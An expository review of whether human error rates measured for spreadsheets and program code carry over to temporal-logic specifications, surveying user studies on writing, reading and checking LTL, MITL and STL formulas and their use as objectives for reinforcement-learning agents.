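# Do spreadsheet and code error rates carry over to logical specifications?

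## The error rates and the specifications they would be applied to

A logical specification is a statement, in a formal language, of what a system must achieve or avoid. Engineers check software and hardware designs against specifications, and roboticists and AI researchers use them to tell a machine what its task is. People make mistakes when they write specifications, as they do when they write spreadsheets and computer programs. Researchers have been counting the mistakes in spreadsheets and programs for decades, and their figures cluster at roughly 1 to 5 errors per 100 cells or lines. Whether it is reasonable to apply those figures to specifications depends on what they measure and on how a specification differs from a spreadsheet.

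### What the spreadsheet and code figures measure

Much of the evidence comes through Raymond Panko, a business-school researcher at the University of Hawaii who collects error studies from many fields. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) expresses their results as base error rates, the long-run number of errors per 100 actions of one kind. For actions that are simple but take some thought, such as doing a calculation or writing a program statement, the rate is usually between 1% and 5%. Average error rates were between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industrial code inspections, and 3.9% of cells in fourteen laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own.

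That range applies to one level of work. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports errors in only 0.2% to 0.5% of purely mechanical actions, such as typing a character or pointing at a cell, but in 2% to 5% of sentences, lines of code and spreadsheet formulas. Practically every finished document or program module contains an error. An error rate therefore means little without its element, the unit over which errors are counted.

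The laboratory studies show how small error rates per cell lead to large error rates per spreadsheet. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, gathers experiments in which about a thousand people, from novices to experienced developers, built spreadsheets from word problems. Errors appeared in 51% of the finished spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. Every word problem had a known solution, so the experimenters could find every error. Known solutions are not always available, which matters a good deal for the comparison with specifications.

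Three different quantities hide behind the phrase "error rate". The base error rate is the rate at which people make errors, before any checking. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a checker finds. The residual error rate is the rate of errors that remain after checking and correction. If the corrections introduce no new errors, then

residual rate = base rate × (1 − detection rate).

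With 4 errors per 100 lines and a check that finds 60% of them, 1.6 per 100 remain.

People detect errors much less reliably than they avoid them. Nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants found an average detection rate of 60%. For a lone inspector reading program code, Panko's 2016 paper gives a rate of 20% to 40%, while the 2008 paper gives 40% to 60%, so the estimate is uncertain. Detection also depends heavily on the type of error. The 2008 paper gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, such as incorrect requirements and omissions.

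The familiar 1% to 5% understates the base error rate in this sense. The code figures count only the errors that inspectors found, and even a team of inspectors typically finds only 60% to 80% of the errors in a module. Most of the laboratory figures count the errors left when participants handed in their work, after they had corrected whatever they noticed. One experiment that counted errors in formula cells before participants had a chance to correct them found a rate of 21%, and another found 9.3%.

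Software companies remove roughly 90% of program errors before delivery, according to Panko. Removing 90% of errors from an initial rate of 1.9% to 3.7% leaves 0.2% to 0.4%, which roughly matches the 0.1% to 0.3% of faulty lines that Panko reported for thoroughly tested code. Spreadsheets in business use get far less testing. Intensive inspections of these spreadsheets found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, not far below the laboratory rate. So programmers and spreadsheet authors make errors at about the same rate, and the large gap between the error rates of their finished products comes mostly from testing.

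### Formulas and traces

A program is a list of instructions. A declarative specification states what must hold and gives no instructions for bringing it about. The most common language for declarative specifications of behaviour over time is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of states. In each state some basic propositions, such as "goal" or "hazard", are true and the others are false. Besides the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), the logic has temporal operators, of which four matter here. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, define them along these lines:

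- G p ("always p"): p is true in the current state and in every later one.
- F p ("eventually p"): p is true in the current state or in at least one later one.
- X p ("next p"): p is true in the state right after the current one.
- p U q ("p until q"): q is true at some point, and p is true in every state before that point.

The table applies some small formulas to four traces of four states each. A dash marks a state in which neither proposition is true.

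| Trace | F goal | G ¬hazard | X hazard | F goal ∧ G ¬hazard | ¬hazard U goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: –, –, goal, – | true | true | false | true | true |
| B: –, hazard, goal, – | true | false | true | false | false |
| C: –, –, goal, hazard | true | false | false | false | true |
| D: –, –, –, – | false | true | false | false | false |

The language gets its expressive power from nesting operators. GF p means that at every point, p is true then or at some later point, so on an infinite trace p is true infinitely often. FG p means that from some point on, p is always true.

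Classical LTL uses infinite traces, while a version called LTLf uses finite ones, which suits tasks that end. The two use the same symbols, but the meaning differs at the end of the trace. In LTLf, X p ("p holds in the next state") is false in the last state whatever p is, because there is no next state. Someone who learned one version and writes in the other can therefore write an incorrect specification without mistyping anything.

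### From a formula to an agent's objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, which a person usually writes as a numerical function. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) presents LTL as an alternative, in which the person writes a formula and the agent should maximise the probability that the formula comes out true. The paper calls plain LTL "simply too unforgiving" for a learning setting and proposes a softened version.

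*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such agents, sets out the construction in four steps. The agent acts, and its environment passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it, so the run becomes a trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …. The formula is true or false of that trace. The score of a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, is the probability that its traces satisfy the formula, and an optimal policy has the highest score.

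*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) lists four ways a formula can be used in reinforcement learning in practice. It can describe a task and be used only to evaluate the agent at the end of training. It can produce a single reward at the end of each attempt. It can produce a continuous reward that grows as the agent gets closer to satisfying the formula. Or it can control a monitor that runs alongside the learner and may block unsafe actions without changing the reward. An error in the formula does different damage in each role, but all four measure the agent's behaviour against the formula as written.

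The labelling function deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Bacchiani points out that a formula can refer to the environment only through labels. In a formula, "hazard" is true in exactly those states for which the labelling function returns that label, whatever the word ordinarily means. In the navigation tasks of Guo and colleagues, the function compares the agent's position with marked regions, and in the robot-arm tasks it uses contact information. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aptly describes the function as a set of event detectors, which can fail.

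Most methods assume that the agent evaluates the propositions in its specification correctly. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) calls this unrealistic in many real settings because of sensor noise, modelling errors, partial observability and limited data. In its example, a mining agent mistakes another mineral for gold, heads for the depot and fails the task. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) defines one function for the true labels and another for the agent's estimate of them, which can be wrong about where the coffee, the office or an obstacle is.

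When a person writes the labelling function by hand, it is an ordinary program, so the error rates for program code apply to it directly. It is unclear whether they also apply to the formula.

### One objective, two errors

Take a small robot with the objective "reach the goal and never enter a hazard". The correct formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hazard.

Only trace A in the table satisfies the formula. Bacchiani builds a running example around the same formula, with holes in a frozen lake as the hazards.

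The author might instead write ¬hazard U goal, a pattern that *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes as avoiding one kind of state until the agent reaches another. The formula sounds close to the sentence, but it bans hazards only until the robot reaches the goal. It is therefore true on trace C, where the robot reaches the goal and then drives into a hazard. This is a translation error, meaning that the formula does not match the sentence its author set out to express.

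This error is also easy to make, because ¬hazard U goal is nearly right for many published tasks. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) defines a "reach-avoid" task as reaching a goal state with no unsafe state up to and including arrival. If the attempt ends on arrival and no goal state is itself a hazard, "until" and "never" are equivalent. They differ if the robot keeps running after it arrives. The same formula can therefore be correct in one project and wrong in another.

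Now suppose the author gets the formula right, and the goal is a charging dock. In Trace A, the robot touches the dock in the third state, leaves in the fourth, and later stops in a corridor with a flat battery. The trace still satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, and that formula matches the sentence. The sentence was wrong, because people wanted the robot to reach the dock and stay there, which would be FG goal ∧ G ¬hazard. This is an intent error, and nobody can find it by comparing the formula with the sentence.

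*Intent Formalization* (2026) similarly distinguishes translating a complete text into logic, where success means fidelity to the text, from turning a user's intent into checkable statements when the user's own description is incomplete. Better translation helps only with the first problem. Engineers make a related distinction between verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks the specification against what people want. The robot with the flat battery passes verification. Greenman and colleagues note that when a tool automatically builds a controller from a well-formed but incorrect formula, the resulting system behaves as specified, whether or not people want that behavior.

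A specification can also be satisfied vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason. The standard example is G(request → F grant), "every request is eventually granted", which is true of any trace that contains no requests. In the lake example, Bacchiani adds a clause requiring that if an event "act" ever occurs, a "reset" must follow. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and later "reset", while the other never meets "act" and so satisfies the clause vacuously. Both satisfy the whole formula with probability one, so the success rate does not distinguish them. The goal-and-hazard formula can have the same problem. If a misspelt name in the labelling function means that "hazard" never becomes true, then G ¬hazard holds on every trace, including those in which the robot is in a hazard.

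Programmers catch many comparable faults by running a program and looking at the result. That requires a test oracle, an independent way to tell whether an output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a leap-year function that returns "false" for 1900, which can be confirmed as correct only by already knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A specification often serves as the oracle for a program, but there is usually no oracle for the specification itself. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a solver, software that works out what a formula implies, may be available for validation while the intention behind the formula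 remains uncertain. A solver can show that trace A satisfies the robot's formula, but only a person can judge that trace A is unacceptable.

### Five differences and their expected direction

Length ought to lower the number of errors per specification. In a collection of business spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, which Panko cites, 9,120 files held over 20 million formula cells, or about 2,200 per file (many of them copies). A fairly typical formula from Guo and colleagues tells an agent to keep returning to a blue region and a green one and always avoid yellow and magenta:

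GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

A formula with nine operators could be treated as the equivalent of one spreadsheet cell or of nine. If the whole formula corresponds to a cell, the spreadsheet rates predict an error in one formula out of every 20 to 100. If each operator does, they predict several times as many errors. This choice changes the predicted error rate more than most of the psychological factors do.

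Abstraction should raise the error rate per element. A single G governs every state the system will ever pass through. Deleting it from G ¬hazard leaves ¬hazard, which constrains only the first state, so a robot that starts in a safe place satisfies the formula even if it later enters a hazard. On Panko's scale, an operator looks more like a complex thought than a keystroke, which would put its error rate at 2% to 5% or above. On the other hand, a declarative specification leaves out the bookkeeping about how to do the task, which causes many errors in programs. Still, Greenman and colleagues found that even experts made mistakes on very simple formulas.

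Having specialists write the specifications should lower the error rate, but perhaps only by about half. Panko reports that inexperienced people typically make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and that error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months of practice. Spreadsheet experiments fit that pattern: business students with at least 250 hours of development experience made errors in 1.1% of cells, against 2.2% for undergraduates on the same task, although with only 17 people in the experienced group the difference was not statistically significant. Halving a 4% error rate would leave 2%, so the specifications would still need checking.

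Errors of intent raise the error rate, but the spreadsheet experiments can't be used to estimate by how much. Participants were given a word problem that was correct by definition, so they could misread it or leave out part of it, but they could not want the wrong thing. The 3.9% cell error rate therefore excludes the kind of error in the charging-dock robot example. The most similar errors in spreadsheet research are model errors, which include incorrect requirements, and inspectors detect almost none of them.

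The missing test oracle raises the residual error rate but not the base error rate, since people make mistakes just as often while writing. Programs reach their users with perhaps a tenth of their original errors because companies test them heavily against known answers. Few companies test spreadsheets that way, so spreadsheets keep most of their errors. Specifications are as hard to check as spreadsheets, or harder, because someone who doubts a spreadsheet can at least redo the sum.

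## Experiments on writing temporal logic

A handful of researchers have run experiments on temporal logic much like the ones on spreadsheets. Participants read an English sentence and write a formula for it, which the researchers compare with a correct one. Each formula counts as one element and is marked right or wrong. Depending on the group, participants got between a fifth and two thirds of their formulas wrong, far more than the 1% to 5% for spreadsheet cells and lines of code. Part of the gap comes from the choice of element, since one formula contains several operators.

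### Four rounds of questions

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, ran what they believe to be the first study of the misconceptions people have about LTL. Two of them had attended a research talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, and they wanted to know how common such mistakes were. Over two years they used questions of three types:

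- Writing: translate an English sentence into a formula.
- Reading: translate a formula into English.
- Trace: decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula.

The first round, in 2020, was mainly meant to find good questions. Ninety students in an applied logic course at a private US university wrote questions for one another and answered them, using software that tended to repeat questions that had drawn conflicting answers. The researchers then kept the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions, and this selection affects every later figure.

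In round 2, a year later, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light: nine trace questions, five reading questions and five writing questions. Round 3 involved 29 researchers with some exposure to LTL, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. Because they were unpaid, each got only nine questions, drawn at random from the same pool, including two writing questions. In round 4, 11 students from the next year's course answered 19 questions about a toy locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud, which helped distinguish slips from wrong ideas about the logic.

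| Round | Participants | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

In all three rounds, people made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. The researchers' error rate was about 60% of the students' rate, not far from the halving Panko reports for experienced people. But the researchers' 28% comes from only 58 formulas, about 16 of them wrong. Treating the 58 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 40%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each researcher wrote two of them.

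The researchers mostly knew what the operators meant. Only 4 of their 116 answers to trace questions showed one of the misconceptions in the study's catalogue. Some of that success is easy to achieve, since a guesser gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Still, the researchers nearly always judged a formula correctly against one trace, yet wrote a wrong formula more than a quarter of the time. A trace question concerns a single sequence of states, whereas a formula has to be right for every possible sequence, including those its writer didn't think of.

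### The missing "always" and other mistakes

The most common mistake was leaving out G. Participants wrote roughly 176 wrong formulas in rounds 2 to 4, and 64 of them were missing a G or, less often, had an unnecessary one. In every round, including the researchers', every writing question had at least one answer that lacked a necessary G. The table shows this mistake for each of the five writing questions. As before, a dash marks a state in which no relevant light is on.

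| Sentence | Correct formula | Formula without the G | A bad trace it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after | G(red → (X ¬red ∧ XX red)) | red → (X ¬red ∧ XX red) | –, red, red, red, … |
| Red is on in exactly one state | ¬red U (red ∧ XG ¬red) | ¬red U (red ∧ X ¬red) | red, –, red, –, … |
| Red cannot stay on for three states in a row | G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ XX red) | ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ XX red) | –, red, red, red, … |
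| Whenever red is on, blue will be on then or later | G(red → F blue) | red → F blue | –, red, –, –, … |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off | red U G ¬red | red U ¬red | –, red, red, red, … |

In English, "whenever" and "cannot" cover all times, but LTL needs an explicit G. Someone who leaves it out gets a legal formula that puts almost no constraint on the system. People also make this mistake when explaining formulas in English. When participants had to explain red → XXX red, which applies only at the first state, researchers read it as a rule about every state in four of their answers.

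The second large group of mistakes left part of the trace unconstrained. For "red is on in exactly one state", many people wrote

F(red ∧ XG ¬red),

The trace red, –, red, –, –, … satisfies the formula "eventually red is on, and from the next state it is always off", because the second red state fits the description and the formula allows an earlier one. The correct version needs "until" to keep the light off beforehand. People who make this mistake seem to treat F ("eventually") as if it picked out the first red state. Two formal-methods researchers and fifteen students did so, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

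Other writers put the right condition at the wrong time. "Red, and then blue" should be written red ∧ X blue, but several participants, including two of the researchers, wrote red ∧ blue, which requires both lights to be on at the same time. Some wrote red where they meant F red, so the red light had to be on immediately instead of at some point. A few got ordinary logic wrong and wrote "red and blue" for "if red, then blue".

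Superfluous operators caused about 25 more errors. A frequent example was G red U ¬red, apparently intended to mean that red stays on until it goes off. *Little Tricky Logic*, a peer-reviewed paper by specialists about misreading LTL, wrongly describes this three-operator formula as unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace makes it true. By the paper's own definition of U, the formula is true if the light is off in the first state, because the right-hand side is then true at once and the left-hand side never has to hold. The formula is therefore equivalent to ¬red.

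Notation caused some of the errors. The students used Electrum, which adds LTL to the modelling language Alloy, and in round 2 its keyword for X was "after". Several students used "after" to join two clauses, as they would in English, and wrote formulas such as "Red after (not Red)". Electrum treated a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted these formulas but gave them the wrong meaning. The board that maintains Alloy has agreed to change this rule. For round 4, the researchers replaced "after" with "next_state", and the students still got 47% of their formulas wrong. This is weak evidence, from only 11 students, that the keyword was a minor cause.

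### Trained students, symposium attendees and novices

In their 2024 follow-up, Greenman and colleagues collected five more sets of answers, three of them about LTLf, the finite-trace version of the logic.

| Group | Logic | Wrong on traces | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trained students, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 trained students, 2024 | LTL and LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
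| 24 symposium attendees | LTL and LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 novices, before any lecture | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 novices, after a lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The trained students were in the final year of a computer science degree or on a master's course at a British university, taking a module on agents that use LTLf to plan and construct their own programs. Before they answered, they had attended a lecture on LTL, done an LTL questionnaire as homework, and attended a lecture on LTLf. The symposium was a 2023 meeting on finite-trace logics in AI that included some of the field's leading researchers. The novices were undergraduates on an embedded-systems course. They answered the first set of questions after only reading a textbook chapter and the second set after a lecture.

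Surprisingly, the researchers did worse than the students, most likely because of the circumstances. The researchers had 15 minutes during a conference and no explanation of LTLf, and only ten finished in time. Only eleven said they knew LTLf in particular. The students had recent teaching, several days, and practice on similar questions. So the 34% error rate probably overstates how often these researchers would make mistakes at their desks, and it is not evidence that expertise does not help.

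The novices' writing hardly improved after the lecture, from 66% wrong to 63%, although the second questionnaire was harder. One of their misconceptions was that X covers all the states up to the one it refers to. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", eleven answers were

G ¬XXX red.

This formula rules out red from the fourth state onwards but doesn't constrain the first three states. It therefore accepts a trace that starts with three red states in a row, which the sentence forbids, and rejects a trace with a single red flash in the tenth state, which the sentence permits.

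Finite traces bring errors of their own. LTLf has a second "next" operator, weak next, which is true in the last state because it does not require a next state to exist. One question asked for a formula saying that blue is on in the first state, off in the second, and keeps alternating. Nine answers from the trained students used weak next throughout:

blue ∧ G(blue → X_w(¬blue ∧ X_w blue)).

A trace with a single blue state satisfies this formula, although the sentence mentions a second state. The same formula with the ordinary X in place of X_w is correct in LTL. Six other answers wrote FG green to express "green is on in the final state" in LTL. That formula works in LTLf, but LTL traces are infinite and have no final state, so the right answer was that LTL cannot express the sentence.

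The most encouraging result comes from the 2023 class, which answered 92% of the earlier LTL questionnaire correctly before moving on to LTLf. That figure covers all three question types, including trace questions, which are much easier than writing questions. Five of the 19 questions were on writing, so if every error had been in a written formula, the writing error rate would have been 30%. A more realistic estimate uses the novices who took nearly the same questionnaire, among whom 76 of 166 wrong answers were written formulas. If the same share applied to the 2023 class, its writing error rate would be about 14%, half that of the 29 researchers on largely the same sentences.

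### How the design affects the rates

Several features of these experiments push the error rates up, most importantly the selection of questions. The researchers wanted to discover misconceptions, so they kept the sentences that had produced many. A random sample of the sentences that engineers actually formalise would surely produce fewer errors, but nobody has run the experiment with such a sample, so how many fewer is unknown. The sentences are still ordinary, though. For example, "Whenever red is on, blue will be on then or later" has the same form as "every request is eventually granted", perhaps the most familiar specification in the field.

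Participants also worked without a semantic checker. In round 2 they could check that a formula was well formed, but the instructions did not allow them to run it and see traces that satisfied it. A writer who saw the trace –, red, red, red, … accepted by a formula meant to forbid three reds in a row would probably notice the missing G. Greenman and colleagues accept that such tools might have reduced errors, and suspect that some students used them anyway. They also point out that a tool does not help when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, because then the two agree. In spreadsheet terms, the experiments measured something close to a base error rate, and the residual rate should be lower when people use good tools.

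Participants also had little incentive to get the formulas right, since students got full credit for any honest attempt and the researchers were unpaid. Ambiguous wording accounted for some errors. In round 2, 18 of the roughly 134 wrong formulas were correct under another reasonable reading of the sentence, such as taking "will turn on" to mean a change from off to on rather than simply being on. Counting those 18 as correct lowers the error rate from 47% to about 41%. In round 4, no wrong formula was correct under another reasonable reading, yet the error rate was also 47%, so ambiguity is not the main explanation.

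Other features of the experiments push the error rates down. The researchers supplied the English sentence, so intent errors could not appear, just as they could not in the spreadsheet experiments. They also supplied the propositions, so participants never had to decide what "red" should mean, whereas someone who specifies a robot's task has to choose the propositions and often program the labelling function too. Nearly every sentence could be translated into the logic. The formulas were short, with a handful of operators and at most two lights. Greenman and colleagues suspect that more complicated settings hide many more problems.

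Each researcher answered only two writing questions, which makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't shift it in either direction. The LTLf experiments have a similar weakness. Respondents had to give one formula for LTL and another for LTLf, so a single wrong idea often counted as two wrong answers. For instance, the 24 formulas with the "exactly once" mistake came from only 14 people.

The upward biases all concern translation, and a project can reduce most of them with better tools, more time and ordinary care. The main downward bias is that the experiments leave out a whole class of error, which better tools or more time would not have revealed. For translation errors alone, a base rate of about 15% to 35% per formula seems a fair estimate for trained people formalising a tricky sentence without help. The rate could be well below that for easy sentences.

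### Formulas with time bounds

In a smaller line of research, participants wrote metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. F[0,30] p means p is true at some moment in the next 30 seconds, and G[0,20] p means p is true throughout the next 20. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is a version that excludes single-point intervals. Engineers use these logics for cars, medical robots and other systems with continuous signals.

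Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015), in *VISPEC*, tested a graphical tool that builds temporal logic formulas from blocks on a timeline. Twenty students with little or no experience of requirements and ten people from industry who worked with requirements each got a 90-second tutorial, then used the tool to formalise ten sentences about a car's speed and engine speed. Experts in logic graded the formulas from 1 to 5. The mean grade was 4.43 for the students and 4.76 for the industry group. They concluded that both groups could formalise requirements accurately.

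That conclusion seems too favorable given the grading scale, on which only a 5 meant a correct formula. A 4 meant an inaccurate formula that automated debugging tools could help to fix, and a 3, the lowest acceptable grade, meant one that an expert could easily correct. The students lost 0.57 points on average. If each formula got a whole-number grade, an inaccurate one lost between one and four points, so between 14% and 57% of the students' formulas were inaccurate, and between 6% and 24% of the industry group's. These wide ranges are compatible with what Greenman's teams found, even though the tool ruled out syntax errors and helped users with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Hoxha and colleagues also found no correlation between the time people spent and their grades, which suggested to them that users were unaware of their mistakes.

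The industry group did clearly better on only one task, which also had the most errors. That task's sentence said that at some point in the first 40 seconds the vehicle speed should go over 80 *and then* the engine speed should stay over 4000 for 30 seconds. Another task had almost the same sentence, with "if" instead of "and". A follow-up study shows that the difference between "and" and "if … then" inside a temporal operator is easy to miss and has large consequences.

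*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes an online survey in which people with a working knowledge of temporal logic wrote MITL formulas directly, to find out whether the graphical tool itself had caused the mistakes. Fainekos (2015) had invited specialists to take part, to find out whether untrained users of the graphical tool could match expert users of the logic in the same amount of time. That comparison would have been valuable here, but by 2016 the survey had produced only a preliminary finding, without an error rate, that people who know the logic make mistakes too.

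One of those mistakes is worth working through. The sentence said that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed v will go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. The correct formula is F[0,30] G[0,20](v > 100). A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

F[0,30]((v > 100) → G[0,20](v > 100)).

If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true and so is the whole formula. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, and the formula is again true. The formula is therefore a tautology, true whatever the car does. At least one user of the graphical tool produced the same tautology for the same sentence, so the tool did not cause the error.

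Dokhanchi and colleagues then wrote software that looks for such faults without any information about what the writer meant. They ran it on 87 formulas from the graphical-tool study, and it flagged 19 of them, or 22%. Five were always true or always false, nine contained a redundant part, and five had a part that made no difference to the result. The 22% is not an error rate per attempt, because 30 people with ten tasks each would have produced up to 300 formulas. More of the 87 could also contain errors, because a formula with the wrong number of seconds in it would pass all three checks.

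The follow-up study contains an instance of the mistake that it describes. One of its example requirements for a simulated car is that within 10 seconds the speed is more than 80 and from then on the engine speed ω stays below 4500. The formula beside it is

F[0,10]((v ≥ 80) → G[0,30](ω ≤ 4500)),

with "if … then" where the sentence has "and". Any car that is below 80 at some moment in the first ten seconds satisfies it. In 1,996 of 2,000 simulated runs the car never reached 80 in that time, and the formula was true regardless. The study reports those runs as a case of vacuous satisfaction and suggests using them to find better test cases. Changing → to ∧ would have made the formula match the sentence.

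### Choosing a formula instead of writing one

Few other controlled experiments study how people write temporal logic. In 2022, Greenman's team knew of only two earlier user studies. One, by Czepa and Zdun, compared LTL with ready-made property patterns and an event-processing language, but it does not explain why people struggle with LTL. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, examines reading rather than writing, and found phrases that even people with prior exposure to formal logic may misunderstand.

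More recent work tries to reduce the errors. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built the LTL Tutor, a free online program based on the catalogue of misconceptions. It takes a correct formula and rewrites it as someone with a particular misconception would. A talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, gives the example of a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination:

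G(on U (¬on ∧ dest)).

Someone who forgets "always" would leave out the G. Someone who thinks that U by itself makes the motor stop on arrival would leave out ¬on and write G(on U dest). In English, a motor that is on "until" the robot arrives normally goes off then, but U only requires the motor to be on beforehand.

The tutor offers these variants as wrong options. When a learner picks one, the tutor updates its estimate of which misconceptions the learner has, explains the likely one with an example trace, and chooses further questions to match. To see whether learners improve, Prasad and colleagues model how the probability of a correct answer changes with the number of questions answered, allowing for differences between students and in formula difficulty. This analysis tests whether people learn to recognise a correct formula, which is easier than writing one, so its results cannot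 replace the error rates for writing formulas given above.

The same talk describes a way to get a formula without writing one. A language model proposes several candidate formulas for an English sentence. For any two candidates, software can find traces that satisfy one and violate the other. It shows some of these traces to a person, who says which are acceptable, and it discards candidates that conflict with the answers. For "red is on in exactly one state", one candidate is r ∧ FG ¬r. The trace red, red, –, –, … satisfies this candidate but violates the correct formula, and a person can see that the light was on in two states without knowing LTL.

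In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL used this method on candidate formulas taken from answers given in the earlier misconception studies. They needed a median of 13 classifications with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three. The method uses the most consistent pattern in the earlier data, which is that people judge traces far more reliably than they write formulas. The 2023 class got 2% of its trace questions and 21% of its formulas wrong. However, the method can only return one of the candidates, so if the language model proposes no correct formula, the best outcome is that the person rejects them all.

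## Experiments on checking specifications

The number of errors left in a specification depends on both how many its author makes and how many its reviewers find. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran two experiments in which people judged specifications others had written. Participants did only moderately better than chance, and experience with formal methods helped them little.

### Capture the flag

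Both experiments used signal temporal logic (STL), which is common in robotics and describes quantities that change over time, such as position and speed. Its operators have time bounds, as in metric temporal logic, and here the bounds were measured in game steps.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) wanted to test a claim researchers often make about temporal logic, that people can read a formal specification and tell what a robot will do. They found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tried its specifications on anyone but its own authors.

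The test was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team has to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Each question showed a starting position and a specification that the blue team's plans would satisfy. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
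- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

A simpler game shows why this is hard. Suppose a blue agent only has to reach a goal within 30 steps and never stand next to a red agent, and the specification is

F[0,20] goal ∧ G[0,15] ¬near_red.

An agent that stays clear of red for 15 steps, passes close to a red agent at step 17 and reaches the goal at step 20 satisfies the formula but loses. A reader who pictures the agent taking a sensible route will expect a win and approve the specification. The reader needs to find only one losing plan to reject a specification, but has to be sure that none exists to approve it.

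Each of the 62 participants answered 30 questions from a pool of 60. Most came from a volunteer panel drawn from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. Unlike the participants in the LTL writing studies, they had an incentive to do well. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best score won a further $25. On average they answered 13.6 questions (45%) correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

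A participant who picked answers at random would have scored 33%. One who approved every specification would have scored about 50%, because half were valid, but would have found no errors. The average participant scored lower than someone who approved everything.

The participants leaned towards approval. Most of their answers were right on valid specifications but wrong on specifications that allowed a loss. If accuracy was above 50% on the valid half and 45% overall, it must have been below 40% on the invalid half. Participants may have rejected a somewhat larger share of the invalid specifications than that, because they got no credit for rejecting one for the wrong reason. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan. They also saw signs of the same bias when they reanalysed the trace questions from *Little Tricky Logic*, where people found it harder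 to recognise a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it.

This bias matters more than the low average because approving a bad specification lets the error into the system, while rejecting a good one just wastes some time.

Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an English text with one proposition per line and indentation for nesting, and a decision tree. They preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The English text had no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols can't be the main obstacle. Length made no significant difference either, though the specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

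People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in scores. They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that the experts rarely check specifications by hand and may never have practised it. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a similar result from a 1993 experiment. People found 56% of the errors, and experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones, though according to Panko the experienced users were faster.

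### Drawing plans before answering

If people approve specifications too soon, requiring them to work through some examples first might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (*STL*, 2024) tried this with 55 adults, using the simpler game described above. Each participant judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols as either valid or invalid.

The control group just answered. Two other groups had to draw plans on the grid, which the researchers call active learning. They had to produce three plans that satisfied a specification and won before approving it, or one plan that satisfied it and lost before rejecting it. For one of these groups, software checked each plan against the specification and refused any that violated it.

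| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No active learning | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

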